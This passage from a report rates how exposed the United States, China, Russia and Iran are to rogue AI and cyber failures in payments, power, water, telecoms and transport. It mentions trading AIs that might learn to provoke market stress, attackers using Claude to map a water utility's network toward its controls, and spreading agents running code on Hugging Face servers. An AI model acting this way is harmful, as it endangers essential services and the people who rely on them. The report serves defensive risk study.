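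Even these scores can't simply replace R. Voo and colleagues rescale each capability between the lowest and highest values among their 30 countries, so a country's score can fall because another country improved. The scores show which countries are ahead, but not whether the top country has a one in ten or a one in two chance of keeping a spreading agent out.

Voo and colleagues also describe three other indices. The Global Cybersecurity Index, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, focuses on domestic resilience, which makes it more relevant to reach, but it relies on governments' self-assessments. The Potomac Institute's Cyber Readiness Index covers 125 countries but does not score or rank them. A 2011 index by the Economist Intelligence Unit and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton covers 19 of the G20 countries and relies largely on economic and resource indicators. Those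 indicators might help show which countries can afford repairs, but they are a weak substitute for data on how long repairs would take.

### What figures for AI use can and can't show

Since no index gives a value for D, the obvious alternative is to measure how much AI and automation each country uses. The government of the United Arab Emirates has one of the boldest plans for using AI. It announced in April 2026 that AI agents would take over half of its sectors, services and operations within two years, with the power to make and carry out decisions. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, ministers' performance reviews will depend partly on how fast they adopt the new standards.

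The plan is still at an early stage. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* reports that in May the Cabinet approved a first list of services for the change and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. The office's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* lists the first four agents, which deal with procurement, tax auditing, customer happiness and technical support. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* describes a workshop for more than 300 officials at the start of the first phase.

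For now, a low D for AI in Emirati public services seems about right. If the plan succeeds and half of the services stop whenever their agents do, D would be 0.5. It could also turn out lower or higher, because the target counts services without weighting them by importance. Losing an agent that answers questions about parking permits would matter less than losing one that pays salaries.

Fallback is at least as important, and the plan could both strengthen and weaken it. UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) promises human support when people need it, and the training could leave staff able to step in, although it covers using AI rather than doing the work without it. At the April meeting the Cabinet also made digital records the official source of core data, and agreed that the government should collect each piece of data once and share it between departments. This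 should save people from filling in many repeated forms, but it could also mean that one corrupted record causes errors in every department that uses it, with no separate copy to check it against.

China's economy-wide "AI Plus" programme, which the State Council launched in August 2025, aims for AI-equipped devices and agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Penetration measures how widely people have adopted AI, not how much they depend on it. China could meet the 2030 target largely through phones and cars with AI features that their owners would hardly miss for a week, or through agents that factories and hospitals can't work without. D would be much higher in the second case.

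Surveys of individual users have the same problem. Microsoft estimated that in late 2025 well over half of working-age people in the Emirates used AI, compared with under a third in the United States. Such figures count someone who asks a chatbot for recipes the same as an engineer who uses one to run a substation. Surveys of online government services have a related weakness. They record what people can do on a website, so a country that offers every service online but keeps its local offices open can get the same score as one that has closed them, despite having a much better fallback.

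Surveys of companies also differ in which firms they include and what they count as AI use. The European Union's statistics agency, Eurostat, leaves firms with fewer than ten workers out of its main figures, while the US Census Bureau's business survey includes them. Small firms tend to use less AI, so the American average would be lower even if firms of the same size used AI at the same rate in both places. Some surveys count only AI used to make a firm's products, while others count any use, including a single employee drafting emails with it. Comparing countries requires asking the same question of the same kinds of firms in the same year.

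Industrial robots are easier to count, but the country that ranks first depends on whether we count all robots or robots per worker. China has by far the most robots in its factories, while South Korea has the most per worker, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The rate per worker is the better starting point because the formula measures losses relative to a country's size. The total matters more for the rest of the world, because a week's stoppage in China's factories would leave far more foreign customers without parts than one in South Korea's. Many robots don't use AI, though. They repeat a fixed movement and would keep working if every AI model in the country failed, although an AI agent that damaged the factory's ordinary computers might stop them.

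The last problem is that heavily automated countries often have better defences and more money for repairs. Their D is then high while R and T are low, so a ranking based on adoption alone will exaggerate their exposure. The United States may be an example. Clarke and Knake thought in 2010 that it combined heavy dependence with weak defences, whereas Harvard's researchers ranked it third in the world for defence in 2022. The methods are too different to show whether American defences improved in between, but the later ranking is a reason to doubt that the most digital country is also the easiest to break into.

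However, a high defence score shouldn't automatically produce a low R for rogue AI. Harvard's index is about what governments do to one another, and defences against foreign hackers do little about a fault in an AI model that a power company installed on purpose. That kind of failure calls for the skills to notice the fault, switch the model off and run the service without it.

The best evidence for D is what happens to a function when its software stops, during an outage or a realistic drill. When the only evidence is an adoption figure, it is safer to give D a range, such as low to medium, and check whether the ranking changes between the two ends.

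## Rating dependence in finance and payments

Failures at banks and exchanges tend to be public, so finance offers better evidence on digital dependence than most essential functions do. The well-known failures came from ordinary software, hackers and botched repairs rather than a rogue AI, so they are good evidence for D but poor evidence for R.

### From a late payment to a bank run

A large bank could let an AI agent schedule its outgoing payments, and the agent could start holding them back because it has misjudged how much money the bank should keep in reserve. Even with nothing stolen and every balance correct, the banks waiting for this money would soon delay payments of their own, because banks fund much of what they send out from what comes in. A software fault at the Bank of New York caused a similar problem in November 1985. The bank couldn't pass government bonds on to their buyers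 and collect the money, but bonds kept arriving and it had to pay for them, so it borrowed more than $20 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve.

*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), mentions two recent stoppages, one at the Bank of England in 2023 and one in the euro area's TARGET settlement system in February 2025. Both ended within about a day, and the records survived.

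Wrong payments are harder to undo than late ones. In August 2020 Citibank accidentally sent almost $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Some of them refused to return about $500 million, and Citibank needed two years of litigation to win it back. If an AI agent made thousands of smaller wrong payments to recipients in dozens of countries, they would be much harder to undo.

Corrupted records are worse still, because the bank no longer knows who owns what. An agent with permission to edit accounts might alter a few balances a day for weeks, and the nightly backups would copy the errors. Staff would then have to find the last clean copy and replay every transaction since. Many American banks belong to Sheltered Harbor, a scheme that keeps copies of account data in vaults isolated from their networks. The vaults protect well against an agent that deletes everything at once,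 but slow corruption could be copied into them too.

If a bank's balances are wrong, customers may withdraw their money before the bank can correct them. In March 2023, depositors worried about losses at Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a single day. A rumour that balances were wrong could start a similar run, even at banks whose records were accurate. A central bank can lend to a sound bank that is short of cash, as the Federal Reserve did in 1985, but it needs records it trusts to tell whether the bank is sound.

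### The trading failures of 2010 and 2012

Automated selling can trigger further selling much faster than a bank run triggers further withdrawals. The American market regulators' official account, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traces that day's "flash crash" to an investment company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth $4.1 billion. The company's program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

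The program wrongly treated volume as a sign of demand. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The contracts lost more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets spread the fall to other markets, and disruption was widespread within minutes, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the futures regulator. Some firms switched off their systems because the prices made no sense, which left hardly any buyers, and a few shares sold for a penny. The program finished in about 20 minutes, and most prices had recovered by three o'clock.

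Accounts of the cause differ. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the same contracts that day, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. In either account, ordinary programs following simple rules caused most of the amplification.

The brokerage Knight Capital lost more money in a similarly short time. On 1 August 2012, while handling 212 customer orders, its order router sent millions of orders into the market in 45 minutes and traded more than 397 million shares. The SEC, the securities regulator, put the loss at more than $460 million. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, so an old function there kept sending orders because it couldn't recognise when an order had been filled. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, Knight's staff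 tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those too.

Knight's repair is a warning about F and T, because engineers on hand and an off switch don't help much if nobody knows which part is faulty.

Unlike either program, a trading AI might form a plan. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI models could learn that they profit from market stress and act to make it more likely. Nobody has observed a model doing this in a real market. A model that did would fit the definition of a rogue AI quite well, since its owner would have asked only for profit.

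### What circuit breakers stop

A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move too far. A five-second pause in the futures market ended the worst of the 2010 crash because it gave buyers time to return. The breakers for the whole stock market did not trip that day because they required a 10 per cent fall. American exchanges now pause all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent and again at 13 per cent, and they close for the day at 20 per cent. They also halt individual shares after sharp moves.

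Circuit breakers respond to price moves, so they may not trigger when a firm is ruining itself. Knight Capital traded in 154 stocks, and only 37 of them moved by more than 10 per cent. Circuit breakers also don't protect payments or account records, so a trading halt would not stop an agent from corrupting a bank's ledger.

Badly designed circuit breakers can make selling worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, as investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. The regulator then suspended the rule. The foreign exchange market has no market-wide circuit breaker, and almost nine in ten of its trades involve the dollar.

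### How much banks rely on AI, and what regulators fear

In June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, surveyed how the financial sector uses AI. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) finds that banks are rapidly adopting AI for fraud detection, credit risk and internal controls, but are more cautious about letting it make core financial decisions. Systematic trading firms and large asset managers adopted machine learning early. The organisations that clear and settle trades are exploring AI for settlement. Firms already use AI agents for fraud detection and customer service, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

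Banks differ considerably in how they use AI. BNY, an American bank, gives some AI agents their own logins and human managers. Many Chinese banks installed models from the AI company DeepSeek in early 2025. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, has said that AI makes practically all its decisions on loans to individuals. But a country can survive a week without new consumer loans much more easily than a week without card payments, so even fully automated lending implies only a modest D.

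Fraud checks matter more because they happen during a payment. If the model fails, a bank can let payments through unchecked, block them, or go back to simpler rules, which are a decent fallback for now. The FSB reports that insurers are gradually replacing or supplementing their older rule-based systems with AI. If banks also scrap theirs, they will unintentionally lose this fallback.

Most official warnings have been about people attacking banks with AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund*. British banks got access at the end of that month to look for their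 own weaknesses. In May the British finance ministry and regulators said frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Adrian and colleagues at the IMF think AI will mainly increase the scale of attacks, by letting attackers find a flaw in shared software and use it against many banks at once. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) report in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that in more than 70 per cent of reported cases so far this year, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers used it. That is more than double the share in 2021.

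After the summer's incidents, Bailey told the G20 governments that cyber risk from frontier AI was the financial system's most immediate concern, and asked firms to prepare for disruption at several firms at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Such warnings assume a human attacker, but they also bear on how far a rogue AI could reach, because a flaw that lets in a criminal also lets in a rogue agent. Bailey's warning is a judgement about what could happen, and no AI system is known to have stopped a national payment system.

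The FSB deals with rogue AI more directly in its final guidance, published on 15 October. It tells firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must get human approval. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the guidance also drops a line from the June draft about treating AI as "synthetic employees" and warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The guidance isn't binding, and human approval is a weak safeguard if an agent can lose $10 million a minute on trades it already has permission to make.

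### How three countries trade and pay

The figures below come mainly from the countries' central banks and market regulators. They don't all measure the same thing, so only large differences between countries are meaningful.

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated share trading | High-frequency firms alone do roughly half, by common estimates | About 29 per cent of turnover (2024) | Unclear, but private individuals do about three quarters of all share trading |
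| Cash and its rivals | Cash makes 14 per cent of consumer payments by number (2024) | About 86 per cent of people use mobile payments | Cash makes less than a fifth of retail turnover by value |
| Concentration | Visa and Mastercard lead in cards, and a few cloud companies serve most large banks | Alipay and WeChat Pay handle over 90 per cent of mobile payments | One company, owned by the central bank, processes domestic card payments |

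American companies make up about half the value of the world's stock markets, and Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, moves more than $4 trillion on a typical day. In February 2021, an error by the Federal Reserve stopped Fedwire for a few hours before staff restored it that afternoon. A longer stoppage would also hurt foreign banks, because so many of them settle in dollars. This increases the damage an American failure could do to others without raising the American D.

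China has deliberately slowed automated trading. Since October 2024, traders have had to report to their exchange before they start using programs to trade. The exchanges supervise an account more closely if it sends or cancels 300 orders in a second, or 20,000 in a day. These rules should limit a runaway trading program, and they make it easier for the exchange to find the account responsible. They do not protect shops whose customers all pay by phone.

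The digital yuan, the central bank's electronic money, might eventually help the shop because some versions work without an internet connection. But people had used it for only about 3.5 billion transactions by November 2025, several years after trials began, while China's payment companies handle more than a trillion a year. Chinese shops must also accept cash, and the central bank fines those that refuse. American federal law doesn't require private businesses to accept cash, although some states and cities do.

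All three countries have plenty of cash, but getting it to the people who need it is harder. Notes and coins equal roughly 8 to 10 per cent of annual GDP in each, though foreigners hold about half of the dollars. When a Google Cloud failure in London hit the payments company Revolut, customers lost cash withdrawals as well as card payments and transfers, according to the FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*. Cash is therefore a much better fallback when people already carry it. Sweden, where few people do, is preparing offline card payments instead. Its central bank set July 2026 as the deadline for making them possible for food, medicine and fuel.

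### Have sanctions made Russia safer?

In March 2022 Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations, and the European Union removed several of Russia's largest banks from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. Cards issued by Russian banks kept working inside the country, because a domestic company had processed those payments since 2015. Russia also has its own card, Mir, and its own messaging system, which banks must now use for domestic transfers.

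This separation has probably lowered Russia's reach for some events. A failure inside Visa or an American cloud company is less likely to stop a Russian shop from taking cards. But Russians still pay mostly by electronic means, so an agent that got into the domestic system could disrupt as much as in many Western countries. In June 2024 attackers flooded the central card processor with junk traffic and briefly disrupted both card payments and instant transfers, which both depend on that one company.

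Separation could also raise reach, because some Russian banks still run Western software that its makers no longer support. The replacements are less familiar to outsiders, and Adrian and colleagues think AI may be less effective against custom-built systems. But they also warn that small suppliers of such systems tend to fix flaws more slowly. Both effects plausibly apply to Russia, and nobody has published figures showing which is larger.

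Even if sanctions did reduce Russia's R from 0.5 to 0.2, slower repairs could cancel the benefit. Exposure would be the same as before if a four-day stoppage lasted ten days instead.

People in a sanctioned country can still lose basic services when a bank goes down. On 17 June 2025, during Iran's war with Israel, a group called Predatory Sparrow claimed to have destroyed the data of Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank with close ties to the armed forces. Customers reported that they couldn't reach their accounts, use their cards or withdraw money, and petrol stations that relied on the bank were disrupted. When attackers traced to Iran flooded American banks with traffic in 2012, customers mainly lost access to websites. Sepah's customers lost more basic services even though the American banks had far more international connections.

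The comparison is limited because wiping a bank's data does more damage than blocking its website. Human attackers, widely linked to Israel, chose Sepah for its military connections, so the case can't be used to predict where a rogue AI would go. But it does show that isolation from international finance hadn't made Iran's domestic banking less dependent on computers.

### Ratings

The ratings in the table are judgements drawn from the evidence above. The first two columns assume that spreading agents disable ordinary servers at the main payment operators for a week. The third assumes that only the AI models fail.

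| Country | D, computers | F, computers | D, AI | Main reason for F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2–0.5 | Several card and transfer networks, cheques and some cash |
| China | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2–0.5 | Two apps dominate, and many people carry no cash |
| Russia | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2–0.5 | One processor, but more recent practice with cash |
| Iran | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Heavy reliance on cards, and high inflation makes cash impractical |

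D for computers is high in all four countries because electronic payments dominate in each. D for AI is given as a range in the three larger countries because most of the evidence is about adoption. F for an AI failure is about 0.5 in all four countries, as long as banks keep their older fraud rules and staff who know how to use them.

Russia's F is the most debatable. In 2025 the authorities repeatedly shut down mobile internet to hinder drones, and many Russians went back to paying in cash. This gave them practice in managing without digital payments, but the banks' own computers kept running, so cash machines could still be refilled and could still check people's accounts. If F were 0.2, Russia's loss would be 60 per cent higher and equal to China's.

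Based on these ratings, China would lose about 4.5 days of normal payments in a week without the main payment operators, and the United States and Russia would lose about 2.8 days each. The countries with the most digital financial markets therefore don't lose the most domestic payments. The American figure excludes the effect on foreign banks that settle in dollars. These banks can't replace the Federal Reserve's system and would have to wait for the Federal Reserve to repair it.

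## Rating dependence in power, water, telecoms and transport

Banks use computers mainly to keep records and send messages, but power companies, waterworks and railways also use them to move machinery. Staff use office computers to send out bills and plan repairs, while control systems open circuit breakers, turn valves and change signals. A control system consists mostly of controllers, which are small, rugged computers beside the machinery, and the screens staff use to send them commands.

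A failure of office computers can stop a service even when the machinery still works. In May 2021 criminals locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company closed the pipeline for about five days as a precaution, although it had no sign that the criminals had reached the controls. A failure of the control system can be worse, because staff may be unable to see what the machinery is doing or to correct it. The harm then depends largely on whether they can run the plant by hand.

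### Running plant by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers hacked three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia at the time (Insurance Journal, 2016). The outages lasted one to six hours, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes. To restore normal operation, crews had to travel to the substations and close the breakers themselves (CCDCOE, *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*). The attackers switched off 30 substations according to Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, or more than 50 according to CyOTE (2025), a programme at Idaho National Laboratory.

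The computers took months to recover fully, according to OT Security Notes, and investigators from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found all three companies still working under constraints after power returned. In the exposure formula, T was therefore a few hours for electricity, even though it was months for the computers. Without manual switching, customers might have had to wait until engineers rebuilt at least part of the control system.

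This is encouraging, but the attack was small. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the attack's effect on the power system as low, because it hit few of the country's customers and ended quickly. Kessler's *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine* (2016) points out that Ukrainians were also used to losing power in winter. The crews had therefore probably had a lot of practice. A country where blackouts are rare may have fewer people who know which breakers to close to restore power.

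In July 2026 attackers locked operators at American water utilities out of internet-connected controllers, and some utilities had to issue boil-water notices and run by hand for long periods, according to CISA. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that the agency saw malicious activity against more than 100 exposed systems that month. Some places lost water pressure or flooded, but officials had no evidence that drinking water became unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) identifies the ability to switch to manual operation as one of the factors that determined how badly each utility was affected.

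A survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, found that only 15 per cent of respondents' organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). In 2023 SANS asked a different question, so the figures don't show a decline, and 56 per cent said they had a documented and practised plan for running their systems in a reduced or manual way. A plan can work for an afternoon and still fail on the third day, when the crews need sleep. Matthew Rogers, a control systems expert at CISA, said of such plans, "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work" (MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*).

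Telecoms have the weakest manual fallback, because nobody can route millions of phone calls by hand. When hackers wiped servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, in December 2023, some 24 million subscribers lost service, many for days. Their only alternative was to use other networks. In Lviv, workers had to switch off street lights by hand because the lights relied on Kyivstar's network. A telecoms failure would also make it harder to run a power grid manually, because repair crews need phones.

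Dependence varies by mode of transport. Drivers can treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign, but air traffic has to slow down or stop without its computers. In November 2026 the United States halted flights nationwide during a run of technology outages, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026), although a CISA official found that outages across the internet were only slightly more frequent than usual. In July 2025 hackers disrupted the Russian airline Aeroflot's computers, and it cancelled dozens of flights in a day. These cases show a high D for aviation in both countries, but they can't show which country would recover faster from the same event.

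### What the counts of exposed control systems show

Security companies scan the internet for control systems that answer. Three recent counts give very different pictures.

| Source | Worldwide total | Countries that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | About 134,000 machines in early 2026 | The United States has over 40,000, and Turkey is second with fewer than 10,000 |
| Bitsight | About 180,000 internet addresses a month in 2025 | Lithuania is far ahead for the size of its industry |
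| Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory | 1.77 million addresses in 2024 | The United States, China and Germany have the most |

The Censys figures come from Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), the Bitsight figures from Umbelino's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (2026), and the last row from Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026). The largest count includes many systems that manage heating and other building equipment, which may explain why it is so much higher. Censys once counted more than 145,000 exposed systems, with South Korea third behind the United States and Turkey, according to HackSignal's *Global Alert*. It now puts the 2024 total at about 129,000. According to Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026), it has removed machines that were probably not real control systems.

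The American lead partly reflects how American operators connect remote equipment. One mobile carrier, Verizon, hosts 10 per cent of the world's exposed machines, according to Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). That is roughly a third of the American total. Many of these machines probably sit behind mobile modems at pumping stations and other sites without staff. Registration records name the carrier, so a researcher who finds an exposed machine often can't warn its owner.

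Total counts also favour small countries, so Umbelino divides each country's count by the energy its industry uses. The United States, China and Russia then fall towards the bottom of the ranking, and Lithuania ranks far above every other country. But this adjustment can make a country with heavy industry look safer than it is, because a few steelworks can use as much energy as thousands of small factories.

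These counts don't justify giving the United States a higher R than China or Russia. Many exposed machines only monitor equipment, and a country with very few exposed machines could still suffer badly if one of them controlled a large dam.

### Four ways of running a grid

The United States has nearly 3,000 electric utilities and about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 3,300 people. A big utility may have a staffed control room and its own security team, while a village waterworks may have one part-time operator. Regional organisations dispatch much of the country's power, deciding minute by minute which plants run. They use AI mainly to forecast demand and handle paperwork. California's grid operator, for example, has tested AI software that reads reports of equipment outages.

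China's grid is far more centralised. State Grid, a government-owned company, supplies more than 1.1 billion people, and China Southern Power Grid covers five southern provinces. Dispatch centres form a hierarchy from the national level down to the county. The law requires the companies to keep their control networks separate from the public internet, which should lower R if they comply. China is also deliberately expanding the use of AI in this system. State Grid announced a large AI model for the power industry in December 2024, and in September 2025 the government set a target of at least five specialised models in wide use across the energy sector by 2027. These models are typically used to inspect power lines and advise dispatchers, so a failure would more often slow staff down than cut off customers' power.

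Russia also has a central dispatcher, and a state-controlled company, Rosseti, owns most of the network. Many of the country's power stations date from the Soviet period. Western suppliers such as Siemens left after the 2022 invasion, and the government has ordered operators of critical systems to replace foreign software, so some plants now combine old machinery with new, less familiar software. Umbelino found that exposure grew in Russia across many types of control system during 2025, which suggests that the age of equipment doesn't stop operators from connecting it to the internet.

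Lithuania is a useful small state to compare with them. It has fewer than three million people, one transmission company and one dominant distributor. In February 2025 it left the Russian-run grid with Estonia and Latvia, and the three ran their power systems alone for about a day before connecting to the rest of Europe. This was good practice in managing without neighbours, but the control computers were working throughout. According to Umbelino, the exposure of one type of substation control system more than doubled in Lithuania in 2025, but he wants investigators to check this before anyone treats it as settled.

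Smart meters, which report electricity use remotely, are a rough measure of automation but a poor guide to D, because a house usually keeps its power when its meter stops reporting. Nearly all Chinese customers have a smart meter, compared with about three quarters of Americans and a minority of Russians.

The best figures on AI in control systems aren't broken down by country. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of organisations in the 2026 SANS survey had deployed or were piloting AI for automation or process control. Of the AI systems in operation, 26 per cent could send data or commands back to the controls, and another 26 per cent of respondents didn't know whether theirs could. So at most about one organisation in ten knowingly lets AI write to its control systems. The article warns that a bad command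 could push temperature or pressure past the equipment's safe limits. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends using software that rejects such values and having a person approve any change that affects safety.

### Does fragmentation protect?

A divided system has no single point of failure, but it gives an intruder more weak operators to try. In a hypothetical country with 100 equal utilities, each with a 20 per cent chance of a break-in, break-ins would affect an average of 20 per cent of supply. If one national company ran everything and had a 10 per cent chance of a break-in, the average would be 10 per cent, but a break-in would affect the whole country at once. In this example, fragmentation raises the average loss but makes a nationwide failure much less likely. It also helps recovery, because unaffected utilities can lend crews to the others.

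The calculation assumes that the break-ins are independent, and often they aren't. More than 500 manufacturers build controllers that use the same CODESYS software, according to Umbelino, so utilities with different brands of equipment could share one flaw. A failure can also spread through the power grid without any further break-ins. In August 2003 a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, staff didn't notice that power lines were failing, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The region's many separate utilities gave little protection because they shared one grid.

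Differences between infrastructure systems have helped protect them from human attackers. Robert Lee, who heads the security company Dragos, told reporters in Japan that until about 2021 infrastructure varied so much between countries and industries that attackers had to custom-build each destructive attack (HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも*). The group that attacked Ukraine's electricity distributors spent about six months studying their systems, according to Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*.

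AI could make that work take much less effort. HeadTopics reports that in January 2026, attackers who had broken into the office network of a Mexican water utility used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude found a machine connected to the water controls and identified it as a possible way in. People directed this attack, but a rogue AI agent could do the same research. If thousands of agents can each study a different utility, the differences between utilities will slow them less than they slowed human hackers.

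Fragmentation probably protects the American power grid more than American water systems. Power companies must meet security standards and can pass the cost on to customers, and Lee thinks this has raised standards across the industry. Water has weaker rules. The Environmental Protection Agency withdrew a cybersecurity requirement in 2023 after several states challenged it in court, and a town with 2,000 customers can't easily pay for a security team. But good security doesn't always deter attackers. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) notes that the July attackers also targeted organisations with mature security programmes.

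### Is old equipment safer?

A mechanical switch with no network connection is safe from any software, including a rogue AI, and people nearby usually know how to use it. If Russia's older plants still rely on such switches, Russia's D is lower than America's and its F may be higher.

Old equipment can still be exposed if someone has connected it to the internet. A Censys founder told The Hacker News (2024) that many industrial communication protocols date from the 1970s and lack the security improvements made elsewhere since. The hardware often stays in service for 20 to 30 years, so operators can't fix this quickly. Cheap converters let them connect old machines to modern networks, frequently with a default password or none. In the 2026 SANS survey, 39 per cent of respondents had seen automated scanning and exploitation of exposed devices, so owners can no longer assume that nobody will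 find an obscure one.

New equipment is not necessarily more secure. Umbelino points out that modern controllers often include web servers and cloud connections, each of which can have its own flaws. According to Dragos figures he cites, fewer than 10 per cent of industrial networks have any monitoring, and 30 per cent of the company's incident investigations in 2025 began because a person felt that something was wrong. Automated plants with nobody on site lack this source of warning.

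Age therefore matters less than connection and staffing. A Soviet-era power station with a full crew and no outside link would be hard for an agent to reach and easy to run by hand. The same station with a remote link and half the crew could be worse off than a modern American one, especially if nobody makes its spare parts any more.

### Volt Typhoon and the missing evidence

The clearest sign that intruders can reach American infrastructure is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States and its allies say works for the Chinese government. In February 2024 they reported that it had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had stayed in some for at least five years. They believed it was preparing to disrupt services in a future conflict. China denies responsibility. The hackers were mostly in office networks, from which they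 could try to reach the systems that control equipment. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, now warns that hostile governments have already placed themselves inside critical infrastructure, according to *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Collins, 2026).

An operator that missed Volt Typhoon's human hackers for five years might also miss a rogue AI agent. But Volt Typhoon worked carefully to stay hidden, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran code on dozens of servers within days, so a careless agent might be easier to catch.

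Less detail is public about intrusions into Chinese or Russian infrastructure than about those in the United States. Police in the Chinese city of Harbin claimed in 2025 that American agents had attacked energy, transport, water and telecoms organisations in the surrounding province. In 2019 American officials told The New York Times that the United States had placed malicious code in Russia's power grid, a report that President Trump called untrue. Neither claim came with a technical report like those American agencies publish about American victims.

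This makes the United States look worse than its rivals for reasons that have little to do with its security. American utilities are easier for researchers to study, and American companies and agencies look for intruders and publish what they find. The lack of reports from Russia and China could mean that their systems are well protected, or that nobody has looked or been allowed to report. Publicity can even lower America's future R if it prompts utilities to repair their systems. Volt Typhoon is therefore a good reason not to give the United States a low R, but it is almost no evidence that America's R is higher than China's.

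### Official steps in 2026

CISA's main response is CI Fortify, which it released in May. POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* (2026) reports that CISA tells utilities to plan for working "weeks to months" without outside connections, and to practise replacing systems or switching to manual operation. Australia's guidance of the same name, *CI Fortify* (2025), sets the target at three months. Plumb's *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks* (2026) reports that CISA and allied agencies followed in July with a guide to isolating vital systems. These plans are for single plants, and isolating a plant is a much smaller job than cutting a whole country off the internet.

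They were written with hostile governments in mind, but they should also help with rogue AI. Most of the AI that can write to control systems does so through the cloud, so a plant that cuts its outside connections usually loses its AI too. Testing whether a plant can run in isolation therefore also tests whether it can run without AI. The 15 per cent figure for manual operation suggests that many plants would currently struggle.

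In December 2025 American and allied agencies issued joint guidance for operators that use AI in control systems, and in October 2026 the National Security Agency warned that such use creates new risks (ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*). On 30 November CISA said it had responded to many incidents in which attackers used AI agents, some of them against critical infrastructure. It judged that the agents exploit the same weaknesses as before, but faster and on a larger scale (MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*).

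All of this is advice and does not oblige a utility to report a fault in its own AI. Alger (2026) reports in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* that CISA has also been withdrawing some of the services it offers to infrastructure operators. Losing them would presumably affect small waterworks most.

### Ratings

The ratings below are judgements that cover power, water, telecoms and transport together, with the most weight on electricity. They assume the same two failures as the finance ratings, each lasting a week. They also assume that the spreading agents disable both office and control computers but damage no machinery.

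| Country | D, computers | F, computers | D, AI | Main reason for the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Many operators can go manual, but few for longer than two days |
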